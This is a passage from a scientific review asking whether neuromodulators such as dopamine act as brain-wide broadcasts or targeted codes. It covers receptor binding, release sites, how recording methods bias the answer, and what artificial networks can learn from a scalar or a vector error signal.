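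The formula also assumes that dopamine stays at one level long enough for binding to settle. Özçete and colleagues argue that dopamine has no steady resting level, because separate vesicles produce brief peaks that slow measurements average over. Suppose that the concentration at a receptor is 1,000 nM for 1% of the time, in peaks of a few milliseconds, and zero otherwise. The average is 10 nM, as in the table. A D2 receptor with a K of 25 nM that bound and released dopamine almost instantly would be occupied about 1% of the time. A receptor with the same K that bound and released it slowly would respond to the average and be occupied 29% of the time.

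Ejdrup and colleagues assume that a dopamine molecule stays bound to a D2 receptor for about five seconds and to a D1 receptor for about a twentieth of a second. In their model, D1 occupancy therefore follows each burst closely, while D2 occupancy builds up over several bursts and takes at least five seconds to recover from one. When all firing stopped for a second, D2 occupancy fell only from about 55% to 45%.

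This makes it harder to explain how D2 cells detect dips in dopamine, as they seem to do. *The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS* reports that dips of 0.5 to 2 seconds strengthened synapses on D2 cells, and that mice needed this strengthening to learn which cues predicted reward. At Ejdrup's rates, even half a second with no dopamine would free only about 10% of the occupied receptors. Either the receptors release dopamine faster than the model assumes, or the cell amplifies a small loss of binding.

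### Noradrenaline and its receptors

Noradrenaline has more kinds of receptor. Özçete and colleagues list nine, in three groups. Alpha-2 receptors mostly lower cyclic AMP, beta receptors can raise it, and alpha-1 receptors act through a different pathway. Alpha-2 receptors are commonly thought to have the highest affinity, followed by alpha-1 and then beta, though the order may differ between cell types.

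On that account, a low level of noradrenaline would act mainly through alpha-2 receptors. As the level rose, these receptors would fill up and their effect would level off, while alpha-1 and beta receptors would begin to respond. A cell with all three types could then respond in opposite ways to small and large increases. Two regions with different mixtures of receptors could also respond differently to the same burst. Such differences could produce the switch between fear and extinction that Giustino and Maren link to the level of arousal.

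Receptors can only turn noradrenaline into different messages where it reaches them. Özçete and colleagues note that some brain areas have many noradrenaline receptors but few noradrenaline axons, while others have many axons but few receptors. Serotonin shows a similar mismatch. In the parietal cortex, the average distance between a serotonin varicosity and one common type of serotonin receptor is about 8 micrometres.

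### How far does the signal reach?

The case for volume transmission rests largely on how few varicosities on dopamine axons have release proteins or synaptic contacts. About 75% have no detectable amount of the proteins that prepare vesicles for release. Özçete and colleagues cite a more recent study that found synaptic contacts at only about 1% of varicosities. Early electron microscopy had put that figure at about a quarter, close to the share with release proteins, which suggested that the varicosities with contacts were the ones that released dopamine. If the newer figure is right, most release must happen at varicosities without synaptic contacts.

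They favour a model in which dopamine from a single vesicle acts only on nearby receptors while the neurons fire at their resting rate. When many neurons fire bursts together, the small clouds of dopamine overlap and activate receptors that no single cloud would. The number of neurons bursting together then determines how widely the signal spreads.

Ejdrup's simulations show how this could work. About 40 release sites in a cube 10 micrometres wide fired a burst while their surroundings stayed at rest. Little dopamine left the cube when the burst was three impulses at 10 per second. Six impulses at 20 per second, which is closer to a natural burst, raised dopamine above 100 nM in a volume ten times that of the cube. A cube of that volume would be about 22 micrometres wide, so the dopamine spread about 6 micrometres beyond each face.

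At rest, the simulated upper striatum had small dopamine hotspots with almost no dopamine between them. In the lower striatum, weaker reuptake let dopamine spread everywhere, and D2 occupancy was about 80%, compared with 55% in the upper striatum. The two regions had the same firing rate and released the same amount of dopamine per vesicle. Some of the regional differences in dopamine that experimenters measure could therefore come from reuptake rather than from different messages.

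Release sites are much sparser in the macaque prefrontal cortex, where the nearest neighbours are about 9 micrometres apart. *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex* (Spühler and Hauri, 2013) reports a simulation of this region in which dopamine averaged 26 nM at rest, with local values from 9.5 to 250 nM. The paper concludes that dopamine is broadcast to every part of the tissue and that each cell responds to changes from its own local baseline. In the strongest simulated burst, half the sites fired at 26 impulses per second for 150 milliseconds, and the average rose to 36 nM. For a receptor that is half occupied at 10 nM, the value the paper considers for the high-affinity state of D1, this rise increases occupancy only from 72% to 78%, so cells far from an active site would have to detect a very small change.

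How far the effect of one release event spreads also depends on the speed of the receptors. Wiencke and colleagues found that one vesicle noticeably increased binding to slow D2 receptors only within about 0.2 micrometres. With fast ones, it still had a clear effect at 2 micrometres, but almost none at 4, the estimated distance to the next synapse.

A signal from a single release site may also be unreliable. In Ejdrup's model, an impulse releases a vesicle at a given site 6% of the time, so during a burst of six impulses only 31% of sites release anything. A receptor that depended on one site would usually miss the burst, while the 40 sites in the cube would together release about 14 vesicles. Mixing the output of many sites would then help by averaging out the failures. However, Özçete and colleagues describe dopamine release sites as having a high probability of release. If so, a cell could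 rely on a few close contacts.

### Release sites next to receptors

*Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling* (Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest challenge to the idea of diffuse release. The researchers grew mouse dopamine neurons together with cortical or striatal neurons on a film that glows when dopamine touches it, which let them see release from single varicosities. On average, 34% of the varicosities in view released dopamine, though this share varied widely.

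The active varicosities lay against the cell bodies or dendrites of other neurons. Axons that touched cells without dopamine receptors released no detectable dopamine. In cultures from mice whose D1 or D2 receptors carried a molecular tag to show their location, 75% of active varicosities were within 1 micrometre of a cluster of D2 receptors, compared with 41% of silent ones. Contact with a receiving cell therefore seems to help determine where an axon can release dopamine.

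All of these results about which varicosities are active come from cell cultures. Bulumulla and colleagues acknowledge that cultured neurons form synapses very readily, even with coated beads. In their cultures, 40% of dopamine varicosities had a classical synaptic structure, compared with the 1% that Özçete and colleagues cite for brain tissue. Most of the other contacts were close but lacked a well-defined cleft.

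The researchers also saw dopamine hotspots about 2 micrometres across in slices of living brain tissue, but did not determine which varicosities produced them. The rest of the evidence from intact tissue is anatomical. In the amygdala, cells with D1 receptors had an average of 8.3 varicosities around their cell bodies, cells with D2 receptors had 4.1, and cells with neither had 0.7.

Receptor clusters also lay close to varicosities more often than chance would predict. The strength of this effect varied by region:

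| | Striatum | Amygdala | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varicosities next to a D1 cluster | 24% | 58% | 34% |
| D1 clusters next to a varicosity | 17% | 9% | 43% |
| D1 contacts left after random shifts of the receptors | 83% | 50% | 49% |

The last row matters most for the striatum, where axons and receptors are so dense that random placement would produce most of the observed D1 contacts. In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, it would produce about half of the contacts.

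The middle row is the best evidence that diffusion still matters. Most D1 clusters and 77% of striatal D2 clusters had no varicosity next to them. If those receptors respond to dopamine, it must diffuse to them. The clusters next to varicosities were larger, however, so their share of the response may exceed their share of the clusters. Bulumulla and colleagues therefore describe a hybrid system, in which close contacts produce a precise signal and some dopamine spills over to other receptors.

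A dopamine neuron sends the same impulses to all its varicosities, so close contacts can only preserve differences that already exist between dopamine neurons. Lowet's model would need optimistic neurons to contact D1 cells more than D2 cells, and pessimistic neurons to do the reverse. Bulumulla and colleagues show that axons preferentially contact cells with receptors, but they did not sort the axons by what the neurons signal.

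### Acetylcholine can trigger dopamine release

Dopamine release can also differ between places because local signals act on the axon itself. About 2% of striatal neurons are interneurons (cells whose axons stay within the region) that release acetylcholine, and dopamine axons have receptors for it. When experimenters stimulate these interneurons, the acetylcholine can trigger an impulse in the dopamine axon without the cell body in the midbrain firing. Dopamine release follows within about 10 milliseconds.

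The two kinds of axon touch no more often than chance would predict, so this also appears to be volume transmission, though very fast. Dopamine in turn inhibits both kinds of axon through their D2 receptors, which could keep the signaling from escalating.

If this happens in ordinary behaviour, the striatum could receive dopamine that the rest of the brain does not, and two parts of the striatum could receive different signals from the same dopamine neurons. Such a signal would not be a broadcast, but it would not be a targeted code as defined earlier either, because the difference would arise in the striatum and not between dopamine neurons. Most of the evidence comes from artificial stimulation, though, and Özçete and colleagues consider this mechanism's contribution in living animals uncertain.

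Acetylcholine may also change what dopamine does after its release. Jang, Constantinople and colleagues (2026) measured both chemicals in rats that used sounds to find water, in a study published in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine’s Dual Role Depends on Millisecond Timing*, dopamine predicted learning when it rose as acetylcholine fell, but predicted how vigorously the rat would move when it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine. The difference in timing was often only tens of milliseconds.

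Acetylcholine could thus determine how striatal cells use a dopamine signal that otherwise looks the same. But these results, as described, are correlational. Acetylcholine can also trigger dopamine release, so some of the dopamine that coincided with acetylcholine bursts may have had a different origin.

Reuptake can also control dopamine locally. In simulations by Ejdrup and colleagues, packing the transporters around a varicosity into tight clusters made them less efficient because they depleted the dopamine near them. Average dopamine rose from 15 to as much as 30 nM within 400 milliseconds, with no change in release.

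### The limit of local decoding

Let s be the history of dopamine release up to the present, and let h be everything else that affects a cell's response, such as its receptors, its recent activity and the acetylcholine around it. The response is then some function of the two:

response = F(s, h)

If the signal s is the same everywhere, cells can still respond in as many ways as there are local states h, but two cells in the same state must respond in the same way.

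The occupancy table shows how strict this is. At a steady 100 nM, dopamine occupies 80% of D2 receptors and 9% of D1 receptors. Raising D1 occupancy to 50% takes 1,000 nM, which also raises D2 occupancy to 98%, so no steady concentration gives 80% for D2 and 50% for D1. The two receptors respond differently to the same concentration, but either response can be calculated from the other. Slow receptors loosen this link from moment to moment because they also reflect earlier dopamine levels, but the same dopamine history still determines both responses.

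Differences in local state can be large. *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* reports that activating D1 receptors produces more cyclic AMP and more PKA activity in striatal neurons than in cortical ones. Recent activity matters even more for learning. *Transient Calcium and Dopamine Increase PKA Activity and DARPP-32 Phosphorylation* reports that, in slices of striatum, dopamine and cortical input produced lasting strengthening of synapses only in combination. Similarly, dips in dopamine strengthened synapses on D2 cells only when the synapse was active and the receiving cell was firing a burst.

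A shared signal can therefore cause very specific learning, but the specificity has to come from information the cells already have. Suppose a rat gets more food than it expected on one occasion and more water than it expected on another, and dopamine release is identical both times. A striatal cell that receives input about taste can respond differently to the two events, but a cell whose other inputs are the same both times can't, whatever receptors it carries.

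## How much does the recording method decide the answer?

The ideal test of whether a neuromodulator is a broadcast would count the molecules reaching individual cells all over the brain while an animal learns. All experiments so far have measured substitutes instead, such as impulses in a few cell bodies or the combined fluorescence of many axons. Depending on the substitute, the recording can hide differences between signals or make identical neurons appear to differ.

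### What each method measures

In microdialysis, a porous probe collects molecules from the fluid between cells for later chemical analysis. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) used it in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation* to measure 21 neurotransmitters and related chemicals at once, but each sample took a minute to collect. Voltammetry detects dopamine within a fraction of a second by measuring the current it produces at a thin electrode. *Amphetamine Elicits Opposing Actions on Readily Releasable and Reserve Pools for Dopamine* explains that microdialysis distinguishes chemicals better than voltammetry does, but its larger probe damages more tissue.

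Acetylcholine produces no such current, so researchers coat electrodes with an enzyme. The brain breaks acetylcholine down into choline, and the enzyme turns choline into a substance that the electrode can detect. *Theta-gamma coupling emerges from spatially heterogeneous cholinergic neuromodulation* reports readings taken 20 times per second at sites 100 micrometres apart.

Two-photon microscopy gives more detail than fibre photometry but is less convenient. It shows individual cells and axons, but only in a small field. *Coordination of rapid cholinergic and dopaminergic signaling in striatum during spontaneous movement* used fields 100 to 700 micrometres wide, which contained up to 15 of the striatum's acetylcholine interneurons. Fibre photometry gives a single weighted average of the fluorescence within 100 to 200 micrometres of the fibre. The fluorescence can come from a calcium indicator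 or from a release sensor, a modified receptor that glows when the neuromodulator binds to it. Optical fibres are about 200 micrometres thick, so an experimenter can implant several in one animal.

| Method | Measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microdialysis | Released chemicals | Over 100 micrometres | A minute or more | Brief events |
| Voltammetry | Released dopamine | Over 100 micrometres | Tenths of a second | Differences between nearby axons |
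| Choline electrodes | A product of acetylcholine | About 100 micrometres | Tenths of a second | Acetylcholine itself |
| Electrode, cell type judged by waveform | Impulses | One neuron | Milliseconds | Certainty about cell type |
| Electrode with optotagging | Impulses | One neuron | Milliseconds | Release, and most other neurons |
| Two-photon imaging | Calcium | Single cells or stretches of axon | Tenths of a second or more | Single impulses, and release |
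| Fibre photometry of cell bodies or axons | Calcium | 100 to 200 micrometres around the fibre | Tenths of a second or more | Differences between neighbouring cells or axons |
| Release sensor with a fibre | Neuromodulator bound to the sensor | As above | Tenths of a second or more | Which neurons released it |
| Multi-fibre array | Calcium or release in several regions | As above, at each fibre | Tenths of a second or more | Differences close to each fibre |

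### How averaging makes signals look uniform

If N neurons all vary equally, with variance σ², and every pair has the correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The r term is the variation that the neurons share, which averaging does not reduce. The other term is the variation private to each neuron, which shrinks as N grows. With r = 0.2 and N = 100, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the average has about 21% of a single neuron's variance. Shared variation makes up 20% of the variance in one neuron but 96% of the variance in the average. For the same reason as in the locus coeruleus, two fibres that each averaged 100 such neurons would correlate at 0.96.

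Averaging also cancels opposite responses. If 60% of neurons increase their activity by 1 and 40% decrease it by 1, a fibre records an increase of 0.2, the same as if every neuron had increased by 0.2. In the feature model of Lee and colleagues, the separate channels sum to an ordinary RPE, so a fibre recording that averaged all of them would look the same under that model and the classic one.

In *Striatal fiber photometry reflects primarily non-somatic activity*, Legaria, Yang and colleagues (2021) divided microscope recordings of ordinary striatal neurons into squares about 12 micrometres wide, roughly the size of a cell body. The brightness of one square predicted an average of 95% of the variance in another, wherever the two squares were. But when they used software to isolate the signals of the cell bodies, one cell's signal predicted only 6% of the variance in another's. Most of the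 light in each square came from the mesh of fine branches around the cells.

Such stray light can also create false clusters. Legaria and colleagues cite earlier reports that striatal neurons active at the same time lie close together. In *Striatal Neurons Are Recruited Dynamically into Collective Representations of Self-Initiated and Learned Actions*, researchers labelled only scattered neurons, which makes each cell's signal easier to separate from its neighbours'. They found very little coordinated activity and argue against compact clusters. However, the individual neurons also responded unreliably, which by itself would lower the correlations between them.

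A fibre's averaging would matter less if the receiving cells averaged over the same volume. In the upper striatum, dopamine typically diffuses 7 micrometres before reuptake removes half of it. A sphere with a radius of 100 micrometres has about 3,000 times the volume of one with a radius of 7. The branches of a striatal neuron can spread over several hundred micrometres, so the whole cell may average about as widely as a fibre does. But the learning rule changes individual synapses, each of which samples a much smaller volume.

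Averaging erases differences much more easily than it creates them, so similarity between two fibres is weak evidence that individual synapses receive the same signal, while a difference is stronger evidence for a targeted code. This helps the case for regional differences in dopamine, as long as the sensor works equally well everywhere. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether their dopamine sensor also responded to noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced noradrenaline neurons, the prefrontal response to water or an air puff fell only slightly.

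### How identical neurons come to look different

Noise alone can make neurons with the same average response look very different. In a hypothetical recording, 40 neurons all respond to juice with an average of 5 extra impulses per second, and each neuron's response varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5. After ten trials, the neurons' measured averages will have a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6. The weakest neuron will typically seem to add about 2 impulses per second and the strongest about 8.

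Testing too few conditions can have a similar effect. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* reports five neurons with discount factors significantly above 1, as if they valued a reward more the later it came. The researchers had not tested three of the five with an immediate reward. When they filled this gap with a conservative estimate from another condition, the discount factors no longer differed significantly from 1.

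Misidentified cells can make a neuromodulatory system's responses look more varied than they are. Before optotagging, researchers often identified dopamine neurons by their slow firing and long-lasting impulses. Mohebi and colleagues checked these signs in 27 optotagged dopamine neurons from the rat ventral tegmental area. The neurons fired 3.7 to 12.9 impulses per second, and most had long impulses, but some had short ones, so impulse shape is not enough to identify them. A sample chosen by impulse shape can include other types of cell and leave out dopamine neurons with short impulses.

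Movement is harder to exclude because animals move more, and at more regular times, as they learn. Coddington and Dudman found that a dopamine neuron's responses to a cue and to starting to move add together. Suppose each response has a size of 1. Early in training, a mouse starts to move at unpredictable times after the cue, so the average activity after the cue peaks only slightly above 1. Later it moves promptly every time, the two responses overlap, and the peak approaches 2. This increase looks like learning that the cue predicts reward, although neither response has changed. Identical neurons in an eager mouse and a hesitant mouse would likewise look different if the experimenter aligned their activity to the cue.

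To deal with this, Mohebi and colleagues compared trials in which rats reached a lit port within one second with trials in which they took more than two. In all 25 neurons whose firing rose significantly after the light came on, the increase was more closely tied to the timing of the light than to the rat's arrival.

### Checking whether a difference is real

A split-half test shows how much of the variety is more than noise. *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex* describes one version, in which the researchers randomly divided the trials in two, averaged a neuron's responses to 34 sounds in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this for ten different divisions. A high correlation shows that the neuron has a consistent pattern of responses to the sounds, but not that neurons differ from each other, because a whole population could share the same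 pattern.

To test for heterogeneity, researchers have to compare neurons. They measure a property of each neuron in one half of the trials and check whether the neurons keep their ranking in the other half. For Dabney's reversal points, the correlation between the halves was 0.58. Each half contains only half the data, so it underestimates the reliability of the full set. The usual correction is

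2 × 0.58/(1 + 0.58) = 0.73

About three quarters of the variance in the full set of reversal points was therefore stable, and a quarter was noise.

Stable differences between neurons can still come from the session rather than the neurons. If a mouse is thirstier on Tuesday than on Monday, both halves of Tuesday's trials will show it. Recording the neurons together is the best protection, but optotagging makes that difficult. The 43 neurons behind the map of future reward came from 21 sessions, 12 of which yielded only one neuron each. Only 46 of the 903 possible pairs came from the same session. The 52 neurons of Avvisati and colleagues came from 30 mice. Even one well-matched pair helps. Millidge and colleagues point out that a neuron sensitive to juice in particular and one sensitive only to overall value were recorded on the same day, so a change in the monkey's tastes can't explain that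 difference.

An algorithm set to sort neurons into five groups will find five groups even in pure noise, so researchers should define the groups using some trials and test them on others. They should also use held-out trials when they examine many variables. If they test a neuron against ten unrelated variables, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the neuron has a 40% chance of appearing to encode at least one. Among 300 neurons, about 120 would appear to do so by chance.

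Even real differences between neurons may only be differences in strength. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports that air puffs inhibited some neurons in the lateral ventral tegmental area much more than others. But when a cue predicted the puff, the inhibition shrank most in the neurons that had been most inhibited (a correlation of 0.69). Eshel's formula for reward responses would predict this pattern.

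Noise correlations measure whether two neurons fluctuate together around their average responses. Eshel and colleagues used them because they can reveal shared input that a comparison of averages would miss. But shared fluctuations need not be specific to dopamine neurons. In *Networks of VTA Neurons Encode Real-Time Information about Uncertain Numbers of Actions*, noise correlations in the ventral tegmental area were strongest when reward arrived, and at that moment they did not differ significantly between pairs of dopamine neurons, pairs of other neurons and mixed pairs. The common cause could therefore be something that affects the whole area, such as licking or alertness.

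### What the experimenter selects

The rule for selecting cells can also determine the answer. If only 60 of 100 dopamine neurons respond to reward, but an experimenter counts a cell as a dopamine neuron only when it responds to reward, every cell in the sample will respond to reward. The flavoured-milk experiment included 46 probable dopamine neurons that responded to reward. This sample suits a study of how reward responses change, but it can't show how common those responses are.

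Optotagging removes this bias, but it still favours neurons that the virus has infected, that the light can reach and whose impulses the electrode can isolate. A sample from one part of the midbrain may also miss neurons in other parts that differ from those sampled.

The task also affects how much neurons appear to differ. Eshel's simple conditioning task had few variables that neurons could encode differently, while Engelhard's virtual maze had many more. But results from richer tasks are harder to interpret because several variables change together. As a mouse runs down a corridor, the time since the start increases and the reward gets closer, so a neuron that tracks one may seem to encode the other.

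### Calcium without impulses

Calcium can enter a neuron's branches without making the cell fire, though researchers often treat a calcium signal as a record of firing. Legaria and colleagues compared the two by recording impulses and fibre photometry at the same place in the mouse striatum. The photometry signal rose for about ten seconds before a mouse moved, while average firing increased only around the start of the movement.

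Larger photometry signals tended to accompany larger increases in firing, but signal size explained only 32% of the variance in firing overall, and from 0 to 98% in individual mice. In the microscope recordings, signals from areas without cell bodies explained more than 90% of the variance in the average brightness of the whole image. Signals from cell bodies explained only about 50% in one of the two main types of striatal neuron and 30% in the other. Legaria and colleagues conclude that photometry of cell bodies may reflect a region's inputs more than its outputs.

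That is a serious concern for studies of the small nuclei that supply neuromodulators, because a fibre above the dorsal raphe might detect input to serotonin neurons that never changes their output. But Legaria and colleagues tested only striatal neurons, whose extensive branches may exaggerate the effect, and they used slow calcium indicators. They also note that the relationship may differ when the fibre records axons in a target region.

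Axonal calcium is closer to what the target receives, but it doesn't measure release either. Local receptors can change how much calcium enters an axon and how readily its vesicles open, and acetylcholine can trigger extra impulses. Release sensors avoid that problem, and their results sometimes differ from recordings of neurons. Earlier studies had linked the activity of basal forebrain neurons to locomotion. In *Dynamic Cholinergic Tone in the Basal Forebrain Reflects Reward-Seeking and Reinforcement*, acetylcholine within the basal forebrain fluctuated as mice explored, but the fluctuations didn't track their locomotion.

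### The slow dopamine signal

Researchers long assumed that slow "tonic" changes in dopamine control motivation, while fast "phasic" changes carry prediction errors for learning (described in Berke, 2018, *What does dopamine mean?*). Microdialysis detected the slow changes, and recordings from anaesthetised animals suggested that these changes arose when dopamine neurons altered their background firing or switched between active and silent states.

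Mohebi and colleagues tested this in rats that chose between two ports for sugar pellets. The chances of reward changed over time, and the rats started trials sooner when recent rewards had been frequent. Microdialysis detected higher dopamine at those times in the core of the nucleus accumbens, but not in the accumbens shell or the dorsomedial striatum. Even a slow method like microdialysis can therefore reveal differences between regions.

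But the optotagged neurons did not change their background firing or fire bursts more often when rewards became more frequent, and none switched between active and silent states. A fluorescent sensor in the accumbens then showed that slow measurement had produced the slow signal. In one-minute averages, dopamine again followed the reward rate. At the sensor's full time resolution, the signal consisted of brief rises and falls. These included a ramp as the rat approached a port, and the ramp was steeper when the rat expected a reward. Four two-second ramps in a minute will raise that minute's average, and taller ramps will raise it further, so a series of one-minute samples looks like a slowly changing level.

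The ramps were also missing from the neurons' firing. On trials with a slow start, dopamine rose before the rat reached the first port in all ten sessions, with no matching increase in firing. Firing and release did rise together after lights and sounds. Mohebi and colleagues conclude that bursts of firing broadcast a learning signal, while local control of release in the accumbens produces the motivational signal. *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation* proposes acetylcholine interneurons as a source of that local control.

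The evidence against slow changes in firing is strong for the recorded cells, but the evidence for local control is less direct. A tracer from the accumbens core labelled only 21% of the dopamine neurons in the recorded area. At that rate, about six of the 27 recorded neurons would project there, although Mohebi and colleagues consider 21% an underestimate. Two more neurons, identified through their axons in the core, behaved like the others. Still, an unrecorded group could produce the ramps. Mohebi and colleagues reply that nobody had reported dopamine neurons whose firing follows value. But in Engelhard's maze, calcium rose in most position-sensitive dopamine neurons as mice moved towards the reward. It is unclear whether firing ramps in some dopamine neurons or their calcium rises without a matching rise in firing.

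### The diffuse acetylcholine system

According to Zaborszky and colleagues, the early measurements that made cortical acetylcholine look uniform also came from microdialysis. The method was well suited to detecting the part of the signal that cortical areas share. *Coordinated Acetylcholine Release in Prefrontal Cortex and Hippocampus Is Associated with Arousal and Reward on Distinct Timescales* notes that microdialysis showed acetylcholine rising during exploration and stress, and higher levels in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep. Those states last for minutes and affect most of the brain. But if acetylcholine doubled in one cortical area for half a second, a one-minute sample would rise by less than 1%.

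Faster measurements challenge the idea that acetylcholine signaling is only slow and diffuse. *Dynamic cholinergic signaling differentially desynchronizes cortical microcircuits dependent on modulation rate and network connectivity* cites rises in acetylcholine that start and peak within hundreds of milliseconds of a relevant event.

Electrodes that detect choline rely on an enzyme that needs oxygen, so a change in oxygen can look like a change in acetylcholine. Santos and Sirota (2021), in *Phasic oxygen dynamics confounds fast choline-sensitive biosensor signals in the brain*, measured both at once and found that oxygen accounted for most of the fast choline signals in the hippocampus, including those that followed running. Oxygen levels also vary from place to place, so they could create false local differences as well as make acetylcholine appear to change faster than it does. The result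 may not apply equally to every electrode design or to the cortex.

Better time resolution doesn't necessarily favour a targeted code either, since the study of the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus found coordinated acetylcholine release in the two regions. The firmest evidence for separate acetylcholine signals therefore comes from methods that avoid choline electrodes, such as Robert's recordings of neurons at the front and back of the basal forebrain. Fluorescent acetylcholine sensors don't rely on the enzyme those electrodes use, so optical fibres in several cortical areas of one animal could test whether release differs as the firing does.

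## What can a network learn from one shared number, and what does a vector add?

A perfect recording would show which signal reaches each cell, but not how much the brain can learn from it. Artificial networks help researchers study how much can be learned from a signal, because the researchers choose which signal the network receives.

To improve, a network has to adjust its synapses according to which ones helped and which did harm. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose a network controls how far a hand moves sideways and how far it moves up, and each movement is off by 1. If moving too far counts as positive and not far enough as negative, the errors could be (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) or (−1, −1). The squared error, a common measure of total error, is 1² + 1² = 2 in all four cases. That number alone doesn't show which way to correct either movement, whereas the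 vector (+1, −1) shows that the hand should move less far sideways and further up.

One number can be enough to train a network with a single output if the number has a sign, as a reward prediction error (RPE) does. A scalar signal is therefore much better suited to learning value than to learning a movement with several dimensions.

### Trying things out

A network that receives only its total error can still learn by making a small random change, keeping it if the error falls and reversing it if the error rises. Suppose its two outputs have errors of +1 and −1. If the first output drops by 0.1, the total squared error falls from 2 to 0.81 + 1 = 1.81, so the network keeps the change. But if the second output happens to drop by 0.1 at the same time, the total rises to 0.81 + 1.21 = 2.02, and the network reverses both changes even though the first one helped.

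Such mistakes average out over many trials, but the number of trials needed grows with the number of things that vary at once. If 100 units vary at once, the combined effect of the other 99 is typically about 10 times as large as a single unit's own effect. Averaging that noise down to the size of the unit's own effect takes about 100 trials.

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated the cost for a simple network that connects N inputs directly to M outputs. They compared three methods, each at its best learning rate:

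- Gradient descent calculates the right direction for every connection. Backpropagation does this in networks with many layers.
- Node perturbation varies the M outputs at random, and is M times slower than gradient descent.
- Weight perturbation varies all M × N connections at random, and is another N times slower.

For a network with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, their formulas imply that the error falls to about 37% of its starting value after 20 examples with gradient descent, 500 with node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation.

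*Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations of layered networks. The time needed to estimate the right direction grew in proportion to the number of connections for weight perturbation, and to the square root of that number for node perturbation. A network with 100 times as many connections would therefore need 100 times as long with weight perturbation and 10 times as long with node perturbation.

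The calculation by Werfel and colleagues is close to a worst case because it assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction. Many real tasks have fewer effective dimensions, which narrows the gap. Node perturbation can also keep up with gradient descent in a very large network if the network has few outputs.

In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) tested whether longer training can make up for the poor signal. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 training images. With one layer of hidden units between input and output, weight perturbation eventually reached about 97% accuracy, close to the 97.5 to 98% that backpropagation reached early in its training. But the training lasted at least 30,000 passes through the images. After ten passes, weight perturbation had reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%. With five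 hidden layers, weight perturbation had reached only 73.1% by then, and the deeper networks did not catch up with backpropagation even with longer training.

In the shallow network, the scalar limited the speed of learning more than the final result. Slow learning would still be a problem for an animal, which can't practise a task a billion times.

### Sending the whole error to every unit

Backpropagation gives each hidden unit its own error signal. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (Clark, Abbott and Chung, 2021) tested a simpler arrangement that broadcasts the same vector of output errors, rather than a single number, to every unit.

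In an ordinary network, broadcasting the output errors isn't enough to determine whether a hidden unit should become more or less active. More activity in the unit may raise one output and lower another, depending on all the connections that follow it. But if there is only one output and all the later connections are positive, more activity in any unit raises the output, so one signed number gives the right direction of change for every unit.

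Clark and colleagues extended this idea to several outputs by giving each unit one value per output. The connections after the first layer are all positive, and each carries a unit's first value only towards the first output, its second value only towards the second, and so on. While the receiving unit is switched on, a connection changes by

Δw = −η(a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …)

where the a's are the sending unit's values, the e's are the output errors and η is the learning rate. Suppose the errors are (+1, −1). If the sending unit's values are (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.6 and the connection weakens, because it contributed mostly to the output that was too high. If they are (0.1, 0.9), the sum is −0.8 and the connection strengthens. Clark and colleagues proved that, for each example, these changes go in the same direction as those of backpropagation, though they can differ in size.

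They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that the networks misclassified:

| Connections | Broadcast vector | Backpropagation, same network | Backpropagation, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every unit in the next layer | 47.6 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Each unit to a small patch | 41.1 | 41.0 | 32.3 |
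| The same connections reused for every patch | 33.7 | 30.9 | 28.8 |

Replacing backpropagation with the broadcast reduced performance only slightly in the first two rows. The special network design that makes the broadcast possible caused most of the total drop in those rows. The proof doesn't cover the third row, where many places share the same connections, and the broadcast did somewhat worse there.

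*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) reports substantially better results than earlier broadcast methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of photographs.

A neuron doesn't obviously have a separate value for each output. Clark and colleagues suggest that a group of neurons could act as one unit, with a separate neuromodulatory signal for each member. Ten categories would then need ten signals, or perhaps four if the brain used a binary code. Alternatively, one neuron could process the values one after another while a single neuromodulator carried the matching error for each. A scalar broadcast would then deliver a vector over time. But the neuromodulator would have to clear between errors, which takes tens of milliseconds for dopamine.

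### Can blurred dopamine carry a vector?

Dopamine from different axons mixes as it spreads through the striatum, so the separate components of a vector signal might be lost. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated this mixing. Their network had to produce four outputs at once, each matching its own target curve for 200 milliseconds. Each of four dopamine neurons signalled the error in one output. Its axon had ten release sites scattered at random through a cube of striatum, and the dopamine from each site fell to 37% over a tenth of the cube's width. Each striatal neuron therefore received a different random mixture of the four errors.

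Random blends can work because the connections from the striatum to the outputs also change during learning. Suppose a striatal neuron mostly receives the first output's error but mostly affects the second output. At first, dopamine trains the neuron mainly on errors it did little to cause. As its outgoing connections change, it affects the first output more, so the errors it receives increasingly match the errors it causes. Researchers call this process feedback alignment.

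After 5,000 trials, the outputs closely matched their targets. When every striatal neuron received the same dopamine signal, learning was no better than when the striatal synapses were fixed. Randomly shuffling the blends made little difference, and feedback that perfectly matched each neuron's effects didn't improve learning much. Striatal neurons thus needed different blends, but not any particular ones. Learning worked best when dopamine spread an intermediate distance. If it spread too far, all the neurons received the same sum, and if it spread too little, hardly any dopamine reached them.

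The result doesn't show that every kind of scalar signal would fail. If the uniform signal is the sum of the four errors, errors of +1 and −1 cancel to 0, and the network can't use that sum as a reward to test random changes.

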